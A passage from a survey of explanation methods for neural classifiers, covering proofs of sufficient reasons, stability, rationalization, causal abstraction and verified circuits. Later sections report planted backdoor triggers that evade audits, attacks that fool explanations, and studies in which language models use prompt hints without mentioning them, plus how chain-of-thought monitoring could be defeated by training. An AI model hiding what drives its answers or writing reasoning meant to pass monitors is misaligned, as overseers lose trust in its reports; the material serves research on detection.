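Much recent work tries to make each check faster. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try interval bounds first and run an exact solver only when these fail. The bounds also simplify the solver's task. This reduced the time per explanation by up to 89.26%, with the largest reductions in bigger networks. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, divide the range of an input into parts and simplify the network separately for each part. They report time reductions of around 40% on some data sets for deeper networks, but for smaller ones the extra work often took longer than the time it saved. Both methods cover feedforward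 ReLU networks, so they don't handle attention.

### Proving the reason on a smaller network

The computation needed to check a reason grows quickly with the size of the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks reasons on a reduced network, in which one neuron replaces several that behave similarly. For each class, the reduced network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If the lowest score in the predicted class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, the reason is sufficient for the original network too.

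If the ranges overlap, the program searches for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the label changes, the input must stay in the reason. Otherwise the reduction caused the overlap, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. The paper illustrates this with a small three-input network that predicts class 2.

| Inputs held fixed | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Sufficient? |
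|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proved |
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
| 3 only | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 only | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

*Ranges of the class scores while the other inputs vary between 0 and 1, from Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, who simplified the merging rule for this example.*

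The method ends with the same reason as the ordinary one-by-one search, but it does most of its computation on small networks. In the main experiments, which used images, the average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a 100-second limit, the average reason for a digit had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary search. A user can stop early because every intermediate reason is already sufficient, although it may be longer than necessary. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of its reasons were sufficient.

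### Models that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search altogether by training a network to give a reason with each prediction. The network has an additional output that assigns each word a number between 0 and 1, and words with at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the program runs the network a second time with the other words replaced. The loss is

prediction error + λ × (error in reproducing the label from the reason) + ξ × (size of the reason).

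The replacements can be blank markers, random words or the result of an adversarial attack, one for each definition of sufficiency. For text, the researchers trained BERT models with blank markers and with random words. They compared these with Anchors and SIS, another heuristic search, both applied to ordinary BERT models.

| Method | IMDB: size | IMDB: blanks / random words | SNLI: size | SNLI: blanks / random words |
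|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12 | 39.6 / 89.1 | 10 | 40.24 / 35.24 |
| SIS | 22.57 | 97.89 / 88.97 | 12.74 | 49.29 / 44.84 |
| Trained with blanks | 28.96 | 98.05 / – | 39 | 95.88 / – |
| Trained with random words | 49.7 | – / 95.67 | 53.69 | – / 95.35 |

*Size of the reason as a percentage of the text, and percentage of reasons that kept the label with each kind of replacement, from Bassan, Eliav and Gur.*

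The trained models took about a millisecond per reason, compared with 15 to 161 seconds for the search methods, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. On SNLI, their reasons kept the label about twice as often as those of the other methods but were much longer. On IMDB, with blanks, SIS did almost as well with shorter reasons.

These percentages are measurements, and training doesn't prove that any individual reason is sufficient. When the other words are replaced with blank markers, a user can check any reason by running the model once more. Checking a reason against random replacements requires sampling, and checking it against all replacements in a perturbation set requires a verifier. The paper tests this last kind of sufficiency only on pictures, using attacks. Like attack accuracy, the result is an upper bound on the share of reasons that are sufficient.

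The reasons from training with random words also deserve some suspicion because they cover about half of each text. In an experiment with digits, reasons approached half the input when the penalty on size was very weak, which the researchers attribute to an arbitrary choice left over from the start of training. The text models may have a similar problem, since any half of a long review is often enough to determine its sentiment.

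Training could also produce a private code in which the network selects "the" whenever its answer is positive and "a" whenever it is negative, then learns to classify the remaining word accordingly. The loss would be low and the reasons would be sufficient for that network, but they wouldn't identify what in the review led to the answer. The reasons shown in the paper include "really hard" and "wandering off the TV", which suggests this doesn't usually happen.

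### Stability and multiplicative smoothing

An explanation can also be a selection of words that the classifier reads while a mask hides the rest. Such an explanation is stable with radius r if revealing any r or fewer of the hidden words leaves the prediction unchanged. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call this hard stability. The idea is that a good explanation already contains the important information, so revealing a few more words should not change the prediction.

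Stability differs from sufficiency, as Gomes and colleagues also point out. Stability concerns what happens when hidden words from the text are restored, while a sufficient reason must withstand replacements that don't occur in the text. Stability also uses the prediction for the selected words alone as its reference, and that may differ from the prediction for the full text. In "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the selection "plot drags" is stable with radius 1 if the prediction stays negative whichever single word is added back, even if the classifier calls the full review positive.

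Proving hard stability directly means checking every combination of hidden words. If an explanation selects 10 words of a 40-word text, there are 174,437 ways to reveal up to five more. Xue and colleagues introduced multiplicative smoothing in 2023 to avoid checking them all. This method replaces the classifier with its average prediction over random copies of the text, in which each word remains with probability λ.

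Revealing a word cannot affect a copy that drops it again, so revealing r words affects at most a share rλ of the copies. The label stays the same if the top class leads by more than 2rλ. Because a lead cannot exceed 1, the radius, which is the number of revealed words the guarantee covers, cannot exceed 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.25, the limit is 2, and the classifier has to predict the label of a 10-word explanation from copies that show an average of 2.5 of its words. As with the other smoothing certificates, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. Jin and colleagues found that smoothing strong enough for larger radii lowered accuracy considerably.

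### How "every" became "most"

Jin and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a percentage. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all ways to reveal up to r hidden words that leave the prediction unchanged. They call this soft stability, and it applies to the original classifier without smoothing. A program draws N of these additions uniformly at random, runs the model on each and reports the share that kept the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, this estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

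N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Taking 738 samples is enough to keep the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, for a text of any length. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it also works for a large language model that classifies text through an online service.

A second theorem, "Certifying Hard Stability", applies when every sampled addition keeps the label. With 688 samples, as in the first section, it shows with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of additions change the prediction. Hard stability requires that none do, but in the 40-word example the 1% bound allows up to 1,744 additions to change it.

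Uniform sampling mostly draws large changes, as with the synonym variants in the first section. Only 30 of the 174,437 additions reveal a single word, so for small radii, checking every addition is often better. Running the model on all 4,526 ways to reveal up to three words would prove or refute hard stability at radius 3.

The researchers tested RoBERTa on six tasks from TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. They selected 25% of the tokens, either at random or by taking those ranked highest by LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or another gradient method. The stability rates clearly separated the methods for image models, where random selection did worst, but the methods were harder to tell apart for RoBERTa. This makes the rate less useful for judging explanations of text. A high rate may come from the classifier rather than the choice of words, since every explanation is perfectly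 stable if the classifier always gives the same answer.

Mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate while largely preserving accuracy. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing changes a lower bound on this rate from 1 − Q/γ to 1 − λQ/γ, where γ is the distance to the decision boundary and Q depends on how strongly the hidden words interact. With Q/γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the bound rises from 0.6 to 0.8. This assumes γ is the same for both classifiers, but smoothing may also move a prediction closer to the boundary.

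### Explanations that change while the label holds

Neither sufficiency nor stability limits how much word scores change when the text changes. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022), Ivankay and colleagues built an attack that replaces words with similar ones to change the scores as much as possible without changing the prediction. The attack lowered the correlation between the old and new scores for every classifier and explanation method they tried.

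A robustness certificate for the label does not prevent the explanation from changing. Suppose a classifier scores a review by the strength of its strongest word of praise and labels it positive if the score is above zero. In a review with "superb" (strength 3) and "moving" (strength 2), the score is 3, and only "superb" has a nonzero gradient. If "decent" (strength 1) replaces "superb", the score is 2, and only "moving" has a nonzero gradient. The Shapley values also change order, from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5. The label stays positive, and a verifier could prove this for every permitted synonym.

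Here the scores change because the computation changes. A method that kept "superb" and its replacement at the top in both cases would be more stable but would describe the second prediction wrongly. Requiring unchanged explanations has the same weakness as requiring unchanged labels, because the correct explanation sometimes changes.

### Two models with identical test results

The preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues that no test of predictions can establish whether a model decides for acceptable reasons. The proof constructs two models, f and f′, that are identical except that f′ also reacts to an input that is always zero in the test data. In text, this input could indicate the presence of a rare trigger word, which makes f′ subtract a large number from the score for "positive".

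The trigger never occurs in the test data, so the two models give the same outputs there. Their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage are identical, as is any other quantity computed from the test inputs, labels and outputs. Once the trigger appears in real use, f′ fails. In a numerical version of the construction, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. An auditor who can inspect the models' sensitivities would see that only f′ reacts to the trigger.

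Shakhovska and colleagues describe the construction as a single hard case that shows what is possible, not as a claim about typical models. They also show that the gap in prediction tests stays small if the trigger is merely rare in the test data. The construction is relevant to security because it matches a planted backdoor.

However, they include certified robustness among the guarantees that cannot distinguish the models, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem covers quantities computed from the test distribution, while a robustness certificate covers altered texts that may never occur in it. If the perturbation set allows inserting any word, adding the trigger to a positive review is a counterexample to the robustness of f′, so no sound verifier can certify f′ on that review, though the same verifier might still certify f. A certificate limited to substitutions from a synonym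 table without the trigger would not reveal this difference.

The paper also uses "explanation fidelity" in an unusual sense, to mean how closely a model's sensitivities match a reference profile. The model f′ scores poorly because it differs from f, even though an explanation that reported how f′ reacts to the trigger would be accurate. The audit therefore requires a trusted reference, which the buyer of a finished model may not have.

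In an experiment with a linear classifier of Telegram messages, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training data. The share of messages that an attacker could get misclassified rose from 28% to 88%, while coverage stayed at its 90% target. The sensitivity profile's distance from the reference rose with the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the 0.20 limit that the paper uses elsewhere. A pass-or-fail audit with that limit would therefore have approved the compromised model.

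The result for a language model was weaker still. Shakhovska and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same task with a planted trigger phrase, and the attack eventually succeeded every time. Conformal coverage and integrated-gradients explanations on clean messages hardly changed. The explanations did not reveal the trigger because the audit used only messages without it, and a word absent from the text gets no score. The researchers report this as a limit of their method.

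A proved sufficient reason could reveal such a trigger without an example of it, if the perturbation set allows the trigger as a replacement. If a single trigger word can change a review's classification from positive to negative, a reason that leaves any word free is not sufficient, because the trigger could replace that word. The only sufficient reason for f′ would then be the entire review, while f might need only a few words.

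## Faithfulness to the model's own computation

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a data set on pneumonia in which patients with asthma died less often than others. Doctors knew these patients were at higher risk and treated them sooner, so more of them survived. A model trained on such records can learn to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A faithful explanation of its predictions would show this, and a doctor who read it would know not to use the model. An explanation that mentioned only the patient's age would be more plausible but would not reveal the problem.

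Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with words that people marked as relevant. Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody knows in advance what computation a large network has learned. Even a simple, readable program can have more than one faithful explanation. In Camburu's example, a program scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". It gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice." a score of 0.7, and "nice" alone is a sufficient reason for that score. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the program would have used "good" if "nice" had been missing. Both explanations are true of the program but describe different facts about its computation, so a claim of faithfulness has to specify which fact the explanation reports.

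### Selecting words before predicting

One way to make an explanation faithful is to build it into the model. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, called the rationale. The predictor sees only the rationale and outputs the label. Nobody has to mark the right words in advance, because the two networks train together on the labels. In the version that Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) use in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, they minimise

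prediction error + λ₁ × |share of words kept − s| + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words),

where s is a target such as 10%. The last term favours unbroken phrases.

This design guarantees that two texts with the same rationale get the same prediction. But the selector also takes the dropped words as input, so changing one of them can change the rationale and therefore the prediction. Camburu illustrates this with an invented model.

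| The text contains | Rationale | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" without either | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0 |

For "The movie is very good", the rationale is "very". Replacing "good" with "long" changes the prediction from 1 to 0, although "good" was not in the rationale. Camburu addresses this by running the whole model again on the rationale alone. The model predicts 0 instead of 1 for "very", which shows that the rationale was not enough.

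The selector can also pass on the label through a private code, like the one with "the" and "a" in the previous section. For example, it could keep the full stop from every positive review and the comma from every negative one. Liu and colleagues show a real case, cherry-picked by their own account, where the rationale for a positive judgement of a beer's appearance was a single full stop.

Camburu's check can miss such a code. If the whole text is a full stop, the selector may keep it, and the prediction stays positive. A check against a perturbation set would detect the code, because a negative review that contains the same full stop gets a negative label.

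### Correlations that selection creates

Researchers call this failure degeneration and have tried several remedies. Some added networks that see the full text, to keep the selector and predictor from settling on uninformative words. Others made the two networks share the component that reads the text. Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the two networks separately and chose the words by a threshold on their scores. Separate training also avoids averaging over all 2ⁿ possible selections from an n-word text, which exact joint training would require. None of these remedies guarantees that a code is absent, because a selector that reads the whole text can always leave a trace of the label in its choice of words.

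Liu and colleagues explain how a code can arise even if the data contain no misleading patterns. Suppose 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, all contain a full stop and a comma. Early in training, the selector happens to keep the full stop in 300 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The presence of a full stop doesn't predict the label, because every review has one. But among the 500 reviews where the selector keeps it as the rationale, 60% are positive. The predictor learns this correlation, and training then rewards the selector for strengthening it.

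To show how little a predictor needs, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick 10% of each beer review at random, with no incentive to choose useful words. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on these fragments in training. The fragments seem to contain little sentiment, because a predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on them. But the 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. It would have if the selector had been signalling the label through its choice of words, because the selector reads new reviews as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the predictor can memorise meaningless fragments than that the selector passes on the label.

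A second test added a third network, an attacker that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker often succeeded against the standard design. For example, if the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select only the full stop from a negative review, and the predictor will label the review positive. Some of the attacker's successes may have involved opinion words, since a review can contain both praise and criticism.

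As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose using the same attacker during training. The predictor must answer "50% positive, 50% negative" whenever it receives the attacker's words, which makes a code based on punctuation useless. The attacker's success rate then fell to around 50%, no better than chance. The rationales also overlapped more with words marked by people in all nine settings tested on beer reviews, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. This overlap measures plausibility, while the attacker's failure is closer to evidence of faithfulness. But another attacker might still succeed, so the measured drop in success rate is not a certificate of faithfulness.

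### Swapping values inside the network

An explanation can also describe the steps a network takes, in which case researchers can test it against the network's internal values. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues (2023) warn against "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's internal workings, and propose causal abstraction as a common theory for mechanistic explanations. Under this theory, researchers check whether changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the proposed algorithm.

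Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. Someone claims that a particular group of neurons holds a + b. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs:

- Run the network on 4, 5 and 9, and record the values of these neurons.
- Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values, and let the rest of the computation continue.
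- Make the same swap in the algorithm. The recorded value of a + b is 9 and c is still 3, so the algorithm returns 12.

If the network also outputs 12, this swap supports the explanation. Other answers would suggest that the neurons hold something else.

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| b alone | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| the final total | 18 |
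| nothing the network uses later | 6 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, few enough to test them all. Agreement on every pair would prove that overwriting these neurons has the same effect on the output as overwriting a + b. It would not show how the network computes the sum, or what happens when the neurons take values that no input produces. For ordinary text there are too many pairs to test, so the accuracy is an estimate from a sample.

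A network may also spread a quantity over several neurons. If one neuron holds (a + b) + c and another holds (a + b) − c, then a + b is half their sum, and neither neuron holds it alone. Researchers therefore search for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the neurons' values that gives each quantity its own coordinates. They swap those coordinates and transform the values back. In most published work the map is linear, such as a rotation, and training adjusts it until as many swaps as possible agree.

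### When every algorithm fits

The strength of the test depends on how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different values in every layer.
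- Every layer can take values that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why this is possible. Since different inputs leave different values in a layer, an unrestricted map can recover a, b and c from those values. It can then produce a coordinate for a + b, even if the network never computed that sum. After the swap, the network passes the test because the map does the addition, combining 9 and 3 and returning values that the later layers turn into 12.

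Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With small reversible networks as maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. These models don't solve the task, so the result falls outside the theorem, which covers only models that do.

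For the largest model, linear maps came close to full agreement only after training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes the test informative, but interpreting the result then requires assuming that networks store quantities linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some quantities are not stored this way, and they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. Repeating the test on an untrained network is a sensible precaution, because if the score is just as high there, it is not evidence of anything training produced.

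The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that a program can find the map from limited data, or that the map works on new inputs. In a simpler task, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments indicate that this was because the maps were too small.

### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

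Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to test every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could carry out each algorithm's steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

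As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, which suggests that a richer task rules out more explanations. XOR rules out few because it has only four possible inputs. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of multiple explanations may disappear in large language models, but say that someone would have to show why.

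Any of the perfect circuits can be used to predict the network's output correctly on the inputs tested. But they may give different predictions about the effect of removing a neuron or retraining one layer, so an explanation that passed every test could mislead a developer who wants to repair the model.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps prove something about the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes a lot of computation. If an explanation describes the model well, a proof can skip many of these inputs and still reach a high bound.

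Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Examining one model suggested a simple mechanism, which measurements confirmed in the others. The model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters for roughly 0.01% of inputs.

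Knowing how the attention head combines numbers makes a first shortcut possible. Gross and colleagues proved that the model is right on an input if it is right on simpler inputs made only from the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input 5, 17, 40, 12, the simpler inputs contain 40, 12 and at most one of 5 and 17. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Further shortcuts treat the attention scores as depending almost only on the size of the number attended to.

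| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Add shortcuts based on the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A crude approximation of a minor component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

*Averages over 151 models, from Gross and colleagues. Operations are rounded to the nearest power of two before conversion.*

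All these bounds are correct even if the explanation is wrong, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation lowers the bound, and in the last row the bound is vacuous. The bound can therefore be used to score explanations, as long as the proofs being compared are of similar length. Among proofs of one type, models that fitted the simple account of attention more closely tended to get higher bounds, and the fit accounted for about 41% of the differences. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, regardless of how it was found.

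The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple description of each matrix leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. In the real model the remainders largely cancel, but a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Interval bounds become loose for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors don't build up.

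The models also lacked the other standard parts of a transformer, such as the layers between attention steps. Their task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an exact definition, while a similar proof about a chatbot would first need a formal definition of a good answer.

### Circuits with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply neural network verifiers to circuits. A circuit C runs with the rest of the network fixed at constant values α, such as zeros. It has a certificate for a region Z of inputs if

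for every z in Z: the distance between C's scores (with the rest at α) and the full network's scores is at most δ.

The proof places a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The search then removes components one at a time, as the search for a minimal sufficient reason frees words. The usual method differs only in checking the condition on sample inputs.

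| Pictures | Sampled: components | Sampled: circuits that hold | Verified: components | Verified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

*Averages per circuit, from Hadad and colleagues. "Hold" means that the condition is true throughout the region. All verified circuits hold, and the sampled method took less than a second.*

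The sampled circuits match the network on the pictures used to find them, but most fail on some slightly altered versions of those pictures. The verified circuits are only a little larger. Hadad and colleagues also let the values outside the circuit vary across everything a region of inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found the usual way, with those values fixed at zero or at their averages, still matched the network.

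A verified circuit may still be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that combines the outputs of six components by XOR, so that the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With inputs x and y, the components output y, x, x, (x XOR y), (x XOR y) and 0. The two x's cancel, as do the two copies of (x XOR y), so the network outputs y. The first component alone is a faithful circuit, but adding the second makes it unfaithful because the output becomes y XOR x. Adding to a sufficient reason, by contrast, never makes it insufficient. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at the first three components, since removing any one of them changes the result, even though the second and third could be removed together.

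The paper proves that this problem disappears if the certificate covers changes to both the inputs and the values outside the circuit, the range allowed for those outside values is wide enough, and values in different parts of the network can occur in any combination. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. That circuit may still not be unique. In the example, the second and fourth components together also output y, so proving that one circuit is faithful doesn't rule out the others that Méloux and colleagues warn about.

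Hadad and colleagues tested only image networks from standard verification benchmarks, and they say that the verifiers limit how large a model can be. Text models face the same obstacles as with certificates that bound a transformer's computation, and the verifier also has to handle the network and the circuit at once.

### What a model writes about itself

Large language models can also explain their answers in words, either afterward or as reasoning written beforehand. No theorem guarantees that this text reflects the model's computation. The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the selected words, but a language model that has written out its reasoning still has access to the whole prompt, so it can derive its answer directly from the prompt regardless of that reasoning.

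Models that generate such explanations are trained to imitate human ones, which favours plausibility. Camburu collected about 570,000 human-written explanations for the sentence pairs in SNLI and trained models to produce similar ones. By searching for suitable inputs, she got a model to generate contradictory explanations, like "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" for the same picture. A contradiction means that either the explanations misdescribe the computation or the computation is flawed. Consistent explanations could still be unfaithful, because a model can give the same wrong explanation every time.

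Other researchers add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used a related design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For one test, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Biasing features like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them.

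Models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints more often but still left out most of them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models now have successors, so these rates may not describe current models.

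A hint test can show that an account is incomplete, but a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of its computation. The hints were also easy to use without any reasoning. Written steps are more likely to matter in a long calculation that the model cannot do without writing anything down, because it then has to read its intermediate results back from the text. Researchers can test this by altering an intermediate result, much like an interchange intervention. If the final answer changes to match, the model used that step. If the answer stays the same after the steps are deleted, the model didn't need them.

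Despite these results, developers use models' written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described such monitoring as imperfect but useful, and warned that the ability to do it may be fragile. For example, training that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.
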